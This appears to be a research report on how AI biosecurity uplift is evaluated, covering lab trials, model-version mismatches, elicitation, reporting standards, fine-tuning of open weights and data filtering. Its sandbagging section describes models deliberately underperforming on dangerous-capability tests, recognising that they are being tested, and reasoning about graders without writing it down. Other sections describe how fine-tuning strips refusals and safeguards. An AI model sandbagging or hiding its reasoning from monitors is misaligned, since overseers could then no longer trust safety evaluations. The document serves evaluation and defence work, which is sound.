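Here p₀ is the control group's success rate, p₁ is the AI group's, and p̄ is the average of the two. Suppose AI doubles the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, so that p̄ is 9.9%. The expression in square brackets is about 1.18, and its square is about 1.395. Dividing by 0.066² (0.00436) gives about 320 people per group, or 640 in total.

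The next table repeats the calculation for other effects, and for the stricter level of 0.005 that the guidelines recommend for planning a trial.

| Success rate with AI | Ratio to 6.6% | People per group at 0.05 | People per group at 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 1.5 | 1,090 | 1,850 |
| 13.2% | 2 | 320 | 544 |
| 19.8% | 3 | 102 | 174 |

With about 76 people per group, Active Site could reliably detect only a very large effect. Because five people in the control group succeeded, 13 of the 77 people in the AI group (about 17%) would have had to succeed to pass the registered test. Active Site calculated that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

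The confidence interval for the difference in the primary outcome runs from 9.9 points in favour of the internet to 6.9 points in favour of AI, which excludes the 21.6-point gain the trial was planned around. As a ratio, the interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have more than doubled people's chances or cut them by more than half. The trial therefore found no significant uplift, but it did not show that there was none.

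A developer that wants to show no meaningful uplift can use an equivalence test, which the guidelines mention as an option. The developer states beforehand the largest uplift it would accept, then checks that the whole interval lies below that limit. Active Site's result would pass with a limit of 10 percentage points but fail with a limit of twice the baseline rate. The developer therefore has to choose between a difference and a ratio before seeing the data, because otherwise it could pick whichever one passes.

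Larger trials are expensive, but staffing may be a bigger obstacle than money. According to METR, the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for SecureBio's virology test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Most of the trial's costs were fixed, so a trial with four times as many participants should cost less than four times as much. METR considers skilled staff harder to find than funding, because the trial occupied a team of four for more than a year.

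Researchers can also choose an outcome that more people achieve, since a given relative increase is easier to detect when the baseline success rate is higher. Confirming that AI helps people grow cells would take about 200 people per group, even though it raised the success rate by a factor of only 1.25. But growing cells is a less direct measure of whether someone could complete the whole project. Active Site suggests larger pilot studies, to better estimate the baseline before choosing a sample size, or longer trials, in which more people could finish.

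### What forecasters expected

Before the results were known, experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) estimated how many participants would complete the core tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compares their estimates with the outcome.

| | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
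| AI and internet | 27% | 5.2% |
| Internet only | 12% | 6.6% |
| Difference | +15 points | −1.4 points |

The forecasters overestimated the novices in both groups, but they were much further off about the group with AI. A true gain of 15 points lies well outside the trial's confidence interval, so chance alone probably doesn't explain their error. Superforecasters came closer than specialists in biosecurity or virology. The specialists knew more about the work, but may have found it hard to imagine doing it for the first time.

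Most forecasters then slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, and their estimates moved closer together. They also predicted that such an outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. This prediction is informed opinion rather than a measurement, but it gives decision-makers a rough idea of how specialists would interpret a worrying result. Recording forecasts also prevents people from claiming afterwards that the result was obvious.

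### The Scale AI and SecureBio study

Zhang and colleagues, from the data company Scale AI, SecureBio and several universities, found a much larger effect in work done entirely on a computer. Across eight sets of tasks, novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks.

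The study had only 57 participants, but it could produce a clearer result than Active Site's because many of them contributed repeatedly. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy spent two months on the written tests, working alternately with and without AI. Comparing each person's results under the two conditions removes much of the variation between people. Another 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds worked on longer tasks, usually one each, either with or without AI.

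The written results come from ten people, so they are less general than the number of answers suggests. Some participants also had experience testing or prompting language models, which most novices lack. Because participants alternated between conditions, they might have learned something from a model and used it on a later question without one, which would make the measured uplift too small.

Other features could have made the measured advantage of having AI too large. Most participants on the written tests earned an hourly wage with no bonus for correct answers. This gave them little reason to cheat, but also little reason to keep searching when they could not find an answer using the internet alone. Someone determined to cause harm might search for much longer. On one of the long virology tasks, however, the researchers gave participants the published paper the task was based on. This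 helped the control group with the hardest part of the search, so it probably reduced the advantage of having AI.

Language models working alone often outscored the novices who used them, so the novices must sometimes have failed to get the best answer from a model, or received it and given a different one. An attacker could avoid the second mistake on a written task by copying the model's answer. In a laboratory, a person has to carry out the advice, so there is no comparable result for a model alone.

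Of the participants, 89.6% reported little difficulty in getting information that could be misused, despite the models' safeguards. This result is self-reported, and novices may not notice when an answer is incomplete.

### Smaller and earlier trials

Before Active Site, hands-on trials were tiny or brief. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson and colleagues) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make harmless bacteria produce a marker molecule. Some had an AI model and the others had only the internet. The pilot was useful for learning how to run such a study, but ten people are too few to estimate uplift reliably. With five in each group, four successes against one would give a two-sided P value of 0.21, so even a fourfold difference could easily be due to chance.

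Anthropic's system cards describe trials in which people write plans instead of carrying them out. Zhang and colleagues report that novice trials with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Claude 4 models found notable uplift in planning how to acquire a weapon, and that the finding contributed to stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4. They also note that earlier uplift studies sometimes had only eight to ten participants. A developer can reasonably add safeguards based on such small studies, but they would be too weak to show that a model is safe.

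Anthropic's expert trials also show that measured uplift depends heavily on the outcome chosen. Participants with AI wrote substantially better protocols, but none that would have worked. Grading protocols for quality can detect progress early, while counting only those that would work comes closer to measuring what an attacker would need.

The best-known trials from 2024, by RAND and OpenAI, each tested whether language models helped people plan a biological attack, and neither found a statistically significant gain. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance* groups both with studies of text-based planning and information retrieval. The two trials showed that researchers could study the question with human participants, but the models they tested were far weaker than today's, so their null results are not evidence that current models provide no uplift.

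### Why computer and laboratory results differ

Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as the control group on computer-based tasks, but they did not complete the core laboratory tasks more often. The usual explanation is tacit knowledge, which is skill that is hard to put into words, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Scientists traditionally learn these skills by working beside someone who has them. If tacit knowledge is the main barrier, a chatbot can improve someone's answers without making that person much better at laboratory work.

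Several findings from Active Site's trial support this view. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which suggests that watching a technique was more useful than reading about it. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Participants who used the models more were not clearly more successful at growing cells, but this is weak evidence because those who were struggling may have asked more questions.

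However, more than half of the control group managed to grow cells, a task that should have been especially difficult for novices without a teacher because it depends heavily on sterile technique and visual judgement. It was also the task on which AI showed the clearest benefit. People can apparently acquire at least some tacit knowledge from videos, written advice and repeated attempts. The AI group could also send the models photographs of their work, but 40% of them never did.

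Assembling DNA was the only one of the five tasks on which the AI group did worse than the control group. Much of the difficulty was in analysing sequences and choosing the right fragments and reagents, which the models often got wrong. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the control group, but was no quicker to request the correct ones. In this task, gaps in the models' knowledge held participants back before manual skill became the main problem.

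This task strongly affected the main result. Fourteen people with AI produced the virus, compared with nine in the control group. But only four of the 14 also completed the other core tasks, compared with five of the nine. A model that analysed sequences more reliably might have changed the outcome without improving anyone's technique.

The two kinds of study also differ in ways unrelated to tacit knowledge. Novices in a laboratory may not recognise a bad answer until an experiment fails days later. They also succeed overall only if they complete every core task, whereas a test gives credit for each correct answer.

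Laboratory trials may misjudge real-world effects, so they do not establish that computer tests exaggerate. METR points out that a trial measures a model's ability combined with people's ability to use it, and that it is still unclear whether trials overestimate or underestimate these effects. Trials could underestimate them because participants may improve with practice, and other companies may build tools that make the same model easier to use. Active Site's trial could overestimate them because it provided a laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to find.

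Researchers could separate these explanations by adding groups to a future trial. One group could receive much longer training in using AI, and another could work with a human coach who has practical experience. If training closed most of the gap, the problem would be how people use the models. If only the coach helped, that would be better evidence that some part of laboratory skill cannot be conveyed through chat.

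## Which version of the model was tested

Active Site's laboratory trial covered a changing set of models. Most evaluations test one model at a time, but often not the version people later use. The tested version may be an earlier checkpoint, or it may have fewer safeguards, different tools or a different limit on computation. Readers can base a decision about the released version on the tested version's score only if they know how the two differed and roughly how much the differences mattered.

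### Why the versions differ

Developers may keep training a model until shortly before release, but outside testers need time to run their tests and check the results. SecureBio, for example, had only eight days with GPT-5.5. McCaslin and colleagues point out that companies' commercial schedules often put internal and external testers under intense time pressure, which makes mistakes more likely.

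Early checkpoints are often less capable than the released model, so tests of them tend to understate what the released model can do. Early checkpoints may also refuse less if the developer adds safety training later, in which case the tests overstate how much help ordinary users get. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

Testing after release doesn't always solve the problem. In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two configurations. Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology. Mythos 5 lacks those safeguards and is available only to a few trusted partners. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* explains that prompts flagged by the safeguards never reached Fable 5. In Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered them instead, and the coding program Claude Code recorded the switch only in a separate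 log entry. Evaluators who used the programming interface (API) got a refusal. They could score it as a failure or retry the prompt on Opus 4.8.

Suppose an evaluator asks 100 biology questions. Fable 5 answers 70 and gets 56 right, and Opus 4.8 answers the 30 flagged questions and gets 18 right. The score is 74% if Opus 4.8's answers count, 56% if flagged questions count as failures, and 80% on the questions Fable 5 answered. The 74% is the accuracy a user of the app gets. An evaluator who overlooked the log would report it as Fable 5's own score.

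### The dispute over o1's system card

OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in December 2024 with a system card that included "preparedness evaluations", its tests for severe risks such as chemical and biological weapons. On many of these tests, o1 scored little better than o1-preview, a version available since September. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, the newsletter writer Zvi quotes an OpenAI employee's explanation that the company had run the preparedness evaluations on an earlier checkpoint that followed instructions less well. The employee said the released model was better than o1-preview in every meaningful way.

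Zvi objected that OpenAI had presented the results as o1's without telling readers about the difference. He added that the results did not describe o1 pro, a separate version, either. On 11 December he asked OpenAI which parts of the card applied to which version, and he had received no substantive reply two days later.

The employee's explanation covers the preparedness evaluations, including the biological ones, which is less than the title of Zvi's post suggests. Zvi also inferred, without confirmation from OpenAI, that the card's refusal tests used a different checkpoint. He assumed that METR, which tested how well the model worked by itself, had used the final o1.

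The US and UK governments' AI safety institutes also tested o1 before its release. Their joint report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) describes an early version that lacked the full safeguards and had trouble using tools and formatting its output. The institutes adjusted their software to compensate, but warned that a version better suited to tools might score higher. The report also calls the tested model "a version of o1 released on Dec 5, 2024", which was the public release date, so readers can't tell how closely the tested model matched the product.

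*Reminder AI safety is also a behavioral economics problem* quotes more of the employee's defence, that preparedness evaluations are meant to certify that models aren't dangerous, not to show off their abilities. But that purpose makes the choice of version more important. A dangerous ability found in a weak checkpoint is probably also present in the stronger released model, but the released model might still succeed where the checkpoint fails. A test meant to rule out danger therefore needs a version at least as capable as the one people will use.

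If two checkpoints share most of their training, results from the earlier one are still evidence of what the later one knows about biology. Zvi Mowshowitz therefore overstated the problem when he wrote that some of the results provided no information about o1. The developer still has to estimate the difference between the two versions, for example by running both on a test that neither has saturated.

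*Reminder* concludes from the dispute that evaluators should make safety tests easier to run, because testing was voluntary and researchers were likely to cut corners on tedious tests. Automated question sets suit this approach well because a developer can rerun them on the final version even when there is no time to repeat expert interviews or a human trial.

### Safeguards on or off

Evaluators can test a model with all its safeguards on, to estimate the uplift users get now, or with its trained refusals removed and its filters off, to estimate the uplift users could get if the safeguards failed. For the second kind of test, developers often use a "helpful-only" version, which they train to follow instructions without refusing.

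| Version tested | What it estimates | Decision it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on, ordinary requests | What most users get now | Whether the product gives too much help to the public or too little to legitimate researchers |
| Safeguards on, with testers trying to defeat them | What a determined user gets now | Whether the safeguards are strong enough for release |
| Refusals removed and filters off | What anyone could get if the safeguards failed or someone stole the weights | How strong the safeguards and security need to be, and whether to publish the weights |

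McCaslin and colleagues recommend testing both with and without safeguards. Anthropic did so when it tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run online influence campaigns. The helpful-only version fell well short of running one by itself, and the fully trained version refused. Anthropic needed the first result to judge the model's ability and the second to see how the released model responds to such requests.

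The two results can also be combined. Suppose 20% of novices complete a harmless planning task with internet search, 22% with the safeguarded model and 40% with a version that never refuses. The uplift is 2 percentage points with safeguards and 20 without. If a share b of the people who want to misuse the model can defeat its safeguards, then

average uplift = (1 − b) × uplift with safeguards + b × uplift without safeguards

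The average is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20, or 3.8 points, if b is 10%, and 11 points if b is 50%. A developer that reports only the 2 points assumes that nobody defeats the safeguards. Neither testing ordinary requests nor testing a helpful-only version measures b, so the developer needs separate evidence of how hard the safeguards are to defeat. The formula holds only if people who can defeat the safeguards would gain as much from the model as everyone else, which may be wrong if they are unusually skilled.

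The GPT-5.5 checkpoints that SecureBio tested had trained refusals but no filters. The results are probably a rough upper limit on what ordinary users get from the released model, because the filters would block some answers, and a rough lower limit on what people could get if all the safeguards failed.

### Elicitation

Even a model that never refuses can score badly if the evaluator's prompts, tools and number of attempts don't draw out its best performance. A test can therefore show that a model has an ability, but not that it lacks one. OpenAI acknowledged in the o1 system card, as quoted by Zvi, that its evaluations gave only a lower bound on potential risks. Zvi replied that deciding whether a model is safe requires an upper bound. Evaluators can't prove an upper bound by trying more prompts, but they can get closer to one with advantages that most users lack, such as a helpful-only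 version, permission to fine-tune the model or more computation.

METR's test of o1 shows how much weak elicitation can matter. METR estimated that around 70% of the failures it observed were probably spurious, with causes such as incorrect tool use. For example, if a model completes 40 of 100 tasks and 42 of its 60 failures are spurious, its success rate with better software could be anywhere from 40% to 82%, because those 42 failures are weak evidence that it can't do the tasks.

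The two government institutes tried to find such faults before running their full tests. They ran o1 on a small set of tasks, read the transcripts, corrected the prompts and software, and repeated the process. The American institute also tested o1 with a programming environment that included biological software. With these tools, o1 scored significantly higher on 600 questions about DNA and protein sequences and approached expert level, but the tools made only a marginal difference on 33 questions about complicated cloning procedures.

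Repeated attempts helped more on the cloning questions. When the institute asked each question 20 times and counted only o1's most frequent answer, o1 matched the human experts. This works if the model gives the right answer more often than any single wrong one. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of three wrong answers 20% of the time, a single attempt is usually wrong, but the most frequent of 20 answers is usually right. Users can benefit from this even if they can't recognise the correct answer.

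A more recent comparison, in *BioVeil MATRIX* (2026), found a smaller gain. A standalone biology model answered 74.6% of the WMDP biology and chemistry questions correctly, compared with 78.5% for a related system that could work in steps as an agent. The 3.9-point gain amounts to about 15% fewer errors. WMDP mainly tests what a model already knows, so tools can help less with it than with questions that require analysing a sequence. Liu and colleagues argue that biology tests need to include software tools because people increasingly use models that have them.

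Elicitation that works well for one model version can work poorly for the next, as with the detailed hints on ABC-Bench. An evaluator who reuses the old prompts to keep the comparison fair may understate the new model's progress. Running each version with both the old prompts and the best prompts found for it would show how much of any difference in scores comes from the prompts.

McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to publish comparisons of this kind, and give an example with a fictional model. The model averages 47.3% with standard elicitation and 52.6% with better supporting software. It reaches 63.7% when it also has higher limits on computation and is scored on the best of five attempts instead of the average. The first gain comes from the software alone, but the second combines more computation with more generous scoring, so a reader can't tell how much each contributed. Changing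 one condition at a time would separate the two effects.

Evaluators also need to decide how much effort is enough. The American and British institutes spent much less on each task than it would have cost to pay a person to do it, and warned that this could understate o1's ability. An attacker might be willing to spend more. Evaluators can check whether they have spent enough by increasing the budget in stages. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, they haven't found the model's limit and shouldn't treat a low score as reassuring.

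### Sandbagging and evaluation awareness

Elicitation becomes harder if the model is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that sandbagging could lead evaluators to underestimate a model's ability to cause harm, and that bad actors might train a model to do it. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) cites earlier work in which leading models did worse on dangerous-capability tests while maintaining their general performance. That work shows that models can sandbag selectively, but not how often they do so without instructions.

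Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises that it is being tested. This need not lead to sandbagging, because the model may still do its best. But awareness could make a safeguarded model refuse more often in tests than in ordinary use, making its safeguards look stronger than they are. With a helpful-only version, the greater concern is that it might give worse answers and appear less capable.

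Recent system cards address both problems, but seldom for biology tests. *Overview*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that in about 29% of transcripts from a behavioural audit, the model privately considered whether it was being tested. It also mentions one case of apparent sandbagging. The audit covered general behaviour, so the 29% is not an estimate for biology questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card treats sandbagging as a research category, with external tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Its tests of biological safeguards are in a separate section.

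Anthropic's check of Claude Opus 4.6 was closer to what a biosecurity evaluator needs, because it used transcripts from the company's dangerous-capability tests. Zvi quotes the method in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic randomly sampled 1,000 transcripts from the final version, a helpful-only version and two partly trained versions. Another Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then graded each transcript for refusals, deliberate inaccuracy, low helpfulness or signs that the tested model had considered any of these. The check is relevant to whether Opus 4.6 performed below its ability in the uplift trial where its results dipped.

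A check like this can detect open or frequent sandbagging but may miss rare or hidden cases. Even if none of 1,000 transcripts showed signs of it, the true rate could still be about 0.3%. The sample also mixes several versions and kinds of test, so the number of biology transcripts from the final version may be much smaller. McCaslin and colleagues note that automated graders have sometimes scored models from their own family more favourably, which is a reason to have people or another company's model regrade some of the transcripts. Grading also depends on what the model writes down. According to *Overview*, researchers examining Mythos Preview's internal workings found that it sometimes reasoned about graders without mentioning them in its written reasoning.

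Scores below chance can also be evidence of sandbagging. On 100 questions with four options each, guessing would produce about 25 correct answers. The probability of getting 10 or fewer by luck is below one in a thousand, so such a score would suggest that the model recognised many of the right answers and avoided them. This method comes from clinical tests that detect faked memory problems. It works only if the evaluator excludes refusals and formatting errors, which also lower the score. It is less useful for SecureBio's virology test, where guessing earns so little credit that a score can't fall far below chance. *Option-Order Randomisation* also warns that a sophisticated model could imitate a weaker model's scores and pattern of answers.

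Researchers are also trying to detect sandbagging from a model's internal activity. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that these detectors vary from model to model and generalise poorly across types of deception. It also describes methods for recovering hidden abilities by further training. To test such methods, researchers build "password-locked" models, which perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. Because researchers know what the model can do with the password, they can measure how much of the ability each method recovers without it. Success with these models is encouraging, but a model that learned to sandbag on its own might be harder to unlock.

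*Auditing Games* describes a way to test evaluators. One team prepared five models, some of which sandbagged on certain tests. The other team had to identify which models sandbagged and on which tests, and state how confident it was. Any of the models could also have harmless quirks, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. These quirks can cause false alarms, so the exercise can show whether a detection method responds to sandbagging or to any unusual behaviour.

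In an ordinary evaluation, comparing versions is the most practical first check. If a later checkpoint does much worse on biology than an earlier one while its other scores hold steady, the evaluator should look for refusals and software faults before considering sandbagging. If those don't explain the drop, the low score shouldn't count as evidence that the model lacks the ability.

### What a report has to state

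STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, sets out what readers need to know about a chemical or biological test. Its first version has 28 criteria in six groups: the threat, the test, elicitation, the model's performance, the baseline and the interpretation. A report scores one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies. The standard covers question sets and agent tasks but not human trials. It assesses only the reporting, so a poor test can get full marks if the developer describes it completely.

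*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the reports fully described its elicitation, gave an example question or stated specifically what result would overturn its conclusions. Quality varied even within a single report. OpenAI's at least partially met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions. All three reports predate the standard's publication, so they show how much developers were disclosing without it.

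Missing details can change the conclusion. In OpenAI's report, o1 and o3 both scored 59% on a single-answer version of the virology test. When SecureBio later tested both models on its harder multiple-response format, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may have been saturated. OpenAI had stated the format, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommended method, but readers could not have known that the models might differ on a harder format.

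Some details are too sensitive to publish, such as the methods testers used to defeat the safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues want the developer to share these details with an independent body, such as a government institute, and include that body's confirmation in the report.

The following facts let readers match a result to a model version. Most come from STREAM. The others, the dates of testing and the identity of any substitute model, are needed because of cases such as Fable 5.

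| What to state | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| The exact version or checkpoint used for each test, and whether it is identical to the released one | Results from several versions may otherwise appear under one product name |
| If the versions differ, the estimated gap in capability and the basis for the estimate | A weaker checkpoint can make the released model look safer than it is |
| Which refusals, filters and other safeguards were active, and how hard testers tried to defeat them | The result may describe ordinary use, determined misuse or a complete failure of the safeguards |
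| The number of refusals, and whether another model answered any questions | A low score may reflect refusals, and a high one may partly belong to a different model |
| The prompts, tools, supporting software and any fine-tuning | Weak elicitation can look like a lack of ability |
| The limits on time and computation, the sampling settings and the number of attempts per question | More computation or more attempts can raise a score without any change to the weights |
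| The number and format of the questions, and any departure from the test designer's method | Scores with the same test name may not be comparable |
| The average and highest scores, the number of runs and the uncertainty | A difference between versions may be due to chance |
| Results under other conditions, or a statement that there were none | Readers can see how much the score depends on the setup |
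| The dates of testing, and how long the developer had to interpret the results before release | Safeguards can change under the same product name, and a rushed review may miss errors |

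## Fine-tuned models and open weights

Even if a developer reports every detail of the version it tested, the result may not apply to a version that someone else makes by fine-tuning its weights. Fine-tuning can make an old biosecurity result wrong in two ways. It can remove refusals, so the model answers questions it used to refuse, or it can add knowledge that the model lacked or restore knowledge that the developer had tried to remove. A developer that has tested a helpful-only version knows roughly what the model would reveal without refusals, but that test is also out of date once fine-tuning adds or restores knowledge.

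### Lost refusals and new knowledge

Suppose a developer gives 200 biology questions to a model and to two fine-tuned copies of it. The developer trained copy A only to stop refusing, and copy B to stop refusing and to know more biology.

| | Correct among the 120 questions the original answered | Correct among the 80 it refused | Raw score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72 | 0 | 36% |
| Copy A | 72 | 32 | 52% |
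| Copy B | 90 | 56 | 73% |

Copy A's raw score is 16 points higher than the original's, but it does no better on the 120 questions that both answered. Its refusal-corrected score is lower, at 52% against 60%, because it also attempts the 80 questions the original refused, which are harder. Copy B's raw score is 37 points higher than the original's, with 16 points from lost refusals and 21 from added knowledge. Without copy A, the developer could tell that copy B had learned something, but not how many of the refused questions the original could have answered correctly.

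A set of harmful requests such as SecureBio's BioTIER detects lost refusals but not new knowledge, because it does not assess the quality of the answers. Questions that models rarely refuse can detect new knowledge but not lost refusals. One test can detect both changes if evaluators score refusals separately from correct answers. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this procedure for three biology tests. A language model classifies each response as a refusal or an attempt, whether or not the answer is correct. Only an explicit statement of unwillingness counts as a refusal, so a deliberately vague answer would look like a lack of knowledge.

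Fine-tuning can raise a model's score without adding to its knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that always choosing the longest answer to WMDP's four-option biology questions scored 46%, compared with about 25% for random guessing. They also trained models on biology text deliberately filled with errors, and the models' scores often rose. They suspect that the models learned from this text to exploit shortcuts in the questions. To reduce this problem, they dropped questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, their models rated each possible answer without seeing the others. A fine-tuned model that improves only on the original multiple-choice format has probably learned the format rather than more biology.

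RAND's 2025 benchmarking included two models fine-tuned to drop refusals. Scores from such models better reflect what a determined user could get than scores from models that still refuse. But evaluators can measure the effect of fine-tuning only if they also test the original model under the same conditions.

Users can also undo a safeguard by accident. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, a method applied after a model's main training to disrupt its internal processing of hazardous topics. It quickly stopped working when they trained the models further on text unrelated to biology. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents could therefore end up with a version that no longer matches the developer's safety results.

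### Filtering data for biological sequence models

Training a model to refuse leaves its knowledge in place. Some developers instead filter hazardous material out of the data before training, so that the model never learns it. If filtering works, someone who removes the refusals gains little.

Evo 2 is an open-weight model trained on DNA sequences instead of text. Its developers left out sequences from viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. Two 2025 studies tested whether further training would restore the model's abilities with these viruses. Wei, Che and colleagues presented their tests, called BioRiskEval, in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, and Black, Hanke and colleagues reported theirs in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*. Both studies used the middle-sized of Evo 2's three versions, so their results may not hold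 for the largest.

| Measured ability | Before further training | After further training | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the sequences of unseen viruses (perplexity, where lower is better), Black and colleagues | 3.83 | 3.55 | 3.73 for a control version trained on viruses that infect only bacteria |
| Ranking the effects of mutations (correlation), Wei and colleagues | 0.034 | 0.164 | Similar to an unfiltered protein model |
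| Recognising mutations that help a virus escape immunity (0.5 is chance), Black and colleagues | About 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.8 for a specialised tool |
| Predicting virulence (correlation), Wei and colleagues | 0.46 | About 0.48 | About 0.26 for a language model not trained on DNA |

The control in the first row is needed because any further training on viruses might improve predictions a little. The gain over the control was not statistically significant, but the test used only 12 unseen viruses and could easily have missed a real difference. Perplexity fell much further on the viruses used for training, from 3.84 to 2.16, so most of the improvement did not carry over to unseen viruses.

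Wei and colleagues found that the model regained more ability on viruses closely related to those in the further training. For unseen species in the same genus, it soon predicted sequences about as well as it predicted harmless DNA from its original training. For unseen genera in the same family, the improvement was much smaller in one case and not significant in the other. A test that uses only close relatives would therefore overestimate how widely the ability had returned.

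The model's ability to rank mutations rose almost fivefold and nearly matched that of a model trained on unfiltered data. The filter therefore left only a small gap between the two models, but neither was good at the task, since a correlation of 0.164 accounts for less than 3% of the variation in the rankings. The score of 0.59 for immune escape is also modest. It means the model would rank a mutation that helps a virus escape above one that doesn't 59% of the time.

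The virulence result is a different kind of failure, because the model already contained information about virulence before any further training. Wei and colleagues found this information in the model's internal activity, but an ordinary test of its outputs would have missed it. Further training greatly improved the model's sequence predictions but barely changed its virulence predictions, so evaluators can't use sequence prediction as a proxy for virulence prediction.

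Neither study tested whether the fine-tuned model could write viable viral sequences, which is arguably the more worrying ability. Black and colleagues note that average scores may be a poor guide to this risk, since a model that usually fails but occasionally produces a workable design could be more dangerous than a consistently mediocre one. They call for highly sensitive rule-out tests that work across genome models. Wei and colleagues consider Evo 2's current abilities too limited to be readily misused.

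Even so, a safeguard that depends on fine-tuning being difficult may not last. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black report in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that an AI engineer with no background in biology used a coding agent to repeat the sequence-prediction result in a weekend. The gain on unseen viruses was again not significant, however, and they consider the misuse risk low.

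### Filtering data for language models

Filtering held up better in the language models that O'Brien and colleagues trained from scratch. They removed 8–10% of the training documents, including most text about hazardous biology, and found no loss of unrelated abilities. When the models had to judge each answer separately, their scores on hazardous biology fell to chance. The models resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens (units of text) of the missing material, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training could withstand. Training on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge either.

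The studies measured different abilities, and nobody applied the same filter and the same amount of further training to both text and genome models, so the different outcomes do not show that filtering works for text and fails for DNA. The outcomes may differ because related viruses share patterns, which let a genome model predict an unseen virus from its relatives, while a precise fact about a laboratory method may appear in only a few documents. O'Brien and colleagues give a similar reason why filtering seems to work for scientific knowledge but not for toxic language, which a model can produce without knowing any particular fact.

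The language models also had only 6.9 billion parameters, and even the unfiltered one answered only about half of WMDP's biology questions correctly. A much larger model might infer some of the missing knowledge from the text that remained. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 300 million tokens is not very many and that stronger methods might recover more. They suggest that good training material could be harder for an attacker to get than computing power, since creating the WMDP data and tests cost over $200,000.

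Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that a user supplies. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and asked each one with and without a passage containing the answer. The filtered models did well when they had the passage. Circuit breaking made them worse at using it, but no combination of safeguards withstood both further training and supplied passages. A filtered model that fails a test without web search may therefore pass the same test with it.

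O'Brien and colleagues expect little uplift from giving the model a search tool, since people could use the same tool themselves, though the model might still help by combining what it finds.

"Filtering" can also mean much milder measures. Before training gpt-oss, its open-weight model, OpenAI removed some hazardous material and roughly halved several biology data sets. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* trained both gpt-oss and OpenAI's o4-mini, which did not have the same cut in biology data, to stop refusing, and then compared them. The two models had similar general abilities and similar biology scores. Halving the data apparently made little difference, but this is weak evidence about the effect of the far more thorough removal in *Deep Ignorance*.

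### Worst-case testing

In worst-case testing, a developer fine-tunes its own model for misuse before releasing it, to estimate the most an attacker could get from it. OpenAI did this with the larger gpt-oss model in 2025. OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical skill, specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

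OpenAI first trained the model to comply with unsafe requests, which cut refusals to nearly zero without reducing general scientific ability. OpenAI then gave the model a web browser and trained it to do as well as possible on biology tasks. On one set of long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored about 0% because it refused everything, while the fine-tuned version scored above an approximate expert baseline of 20%.

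The fine-tuned model fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, although OpenAI had trained it specifically for that task. This is better evidence of a limit than a low score from a model without that training would be. On OpenAI's biology tests, the fine-tuned model scored one point higher than the company's closed model o3 on one test and lower on the rest. On SecureBio's four question sets, it performed about as well as o3 on average.

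OpenAI had already judged that o3 was below its "High" threshold, the point at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned gpt-oss did not reach the threshold either. Most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and from web browsing, so fine-tuning this model mainly exposed ability it already had.

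### How far to trust the worst case

Like other forms of elicitation, worst-case testing can't prove an upper bound. Its result is close to the true worst case only if the developer tries at least as hard as any likely attacker, with methods at least as good. There is a strong case that OpenAI met this condition for individuals and small groups, because it used its own advanced training methods and data that a novice would struggle to assemble. The case is weaker for a government or a rival AI company, and it weakens over time because people can apply better methods to the same weights years later.

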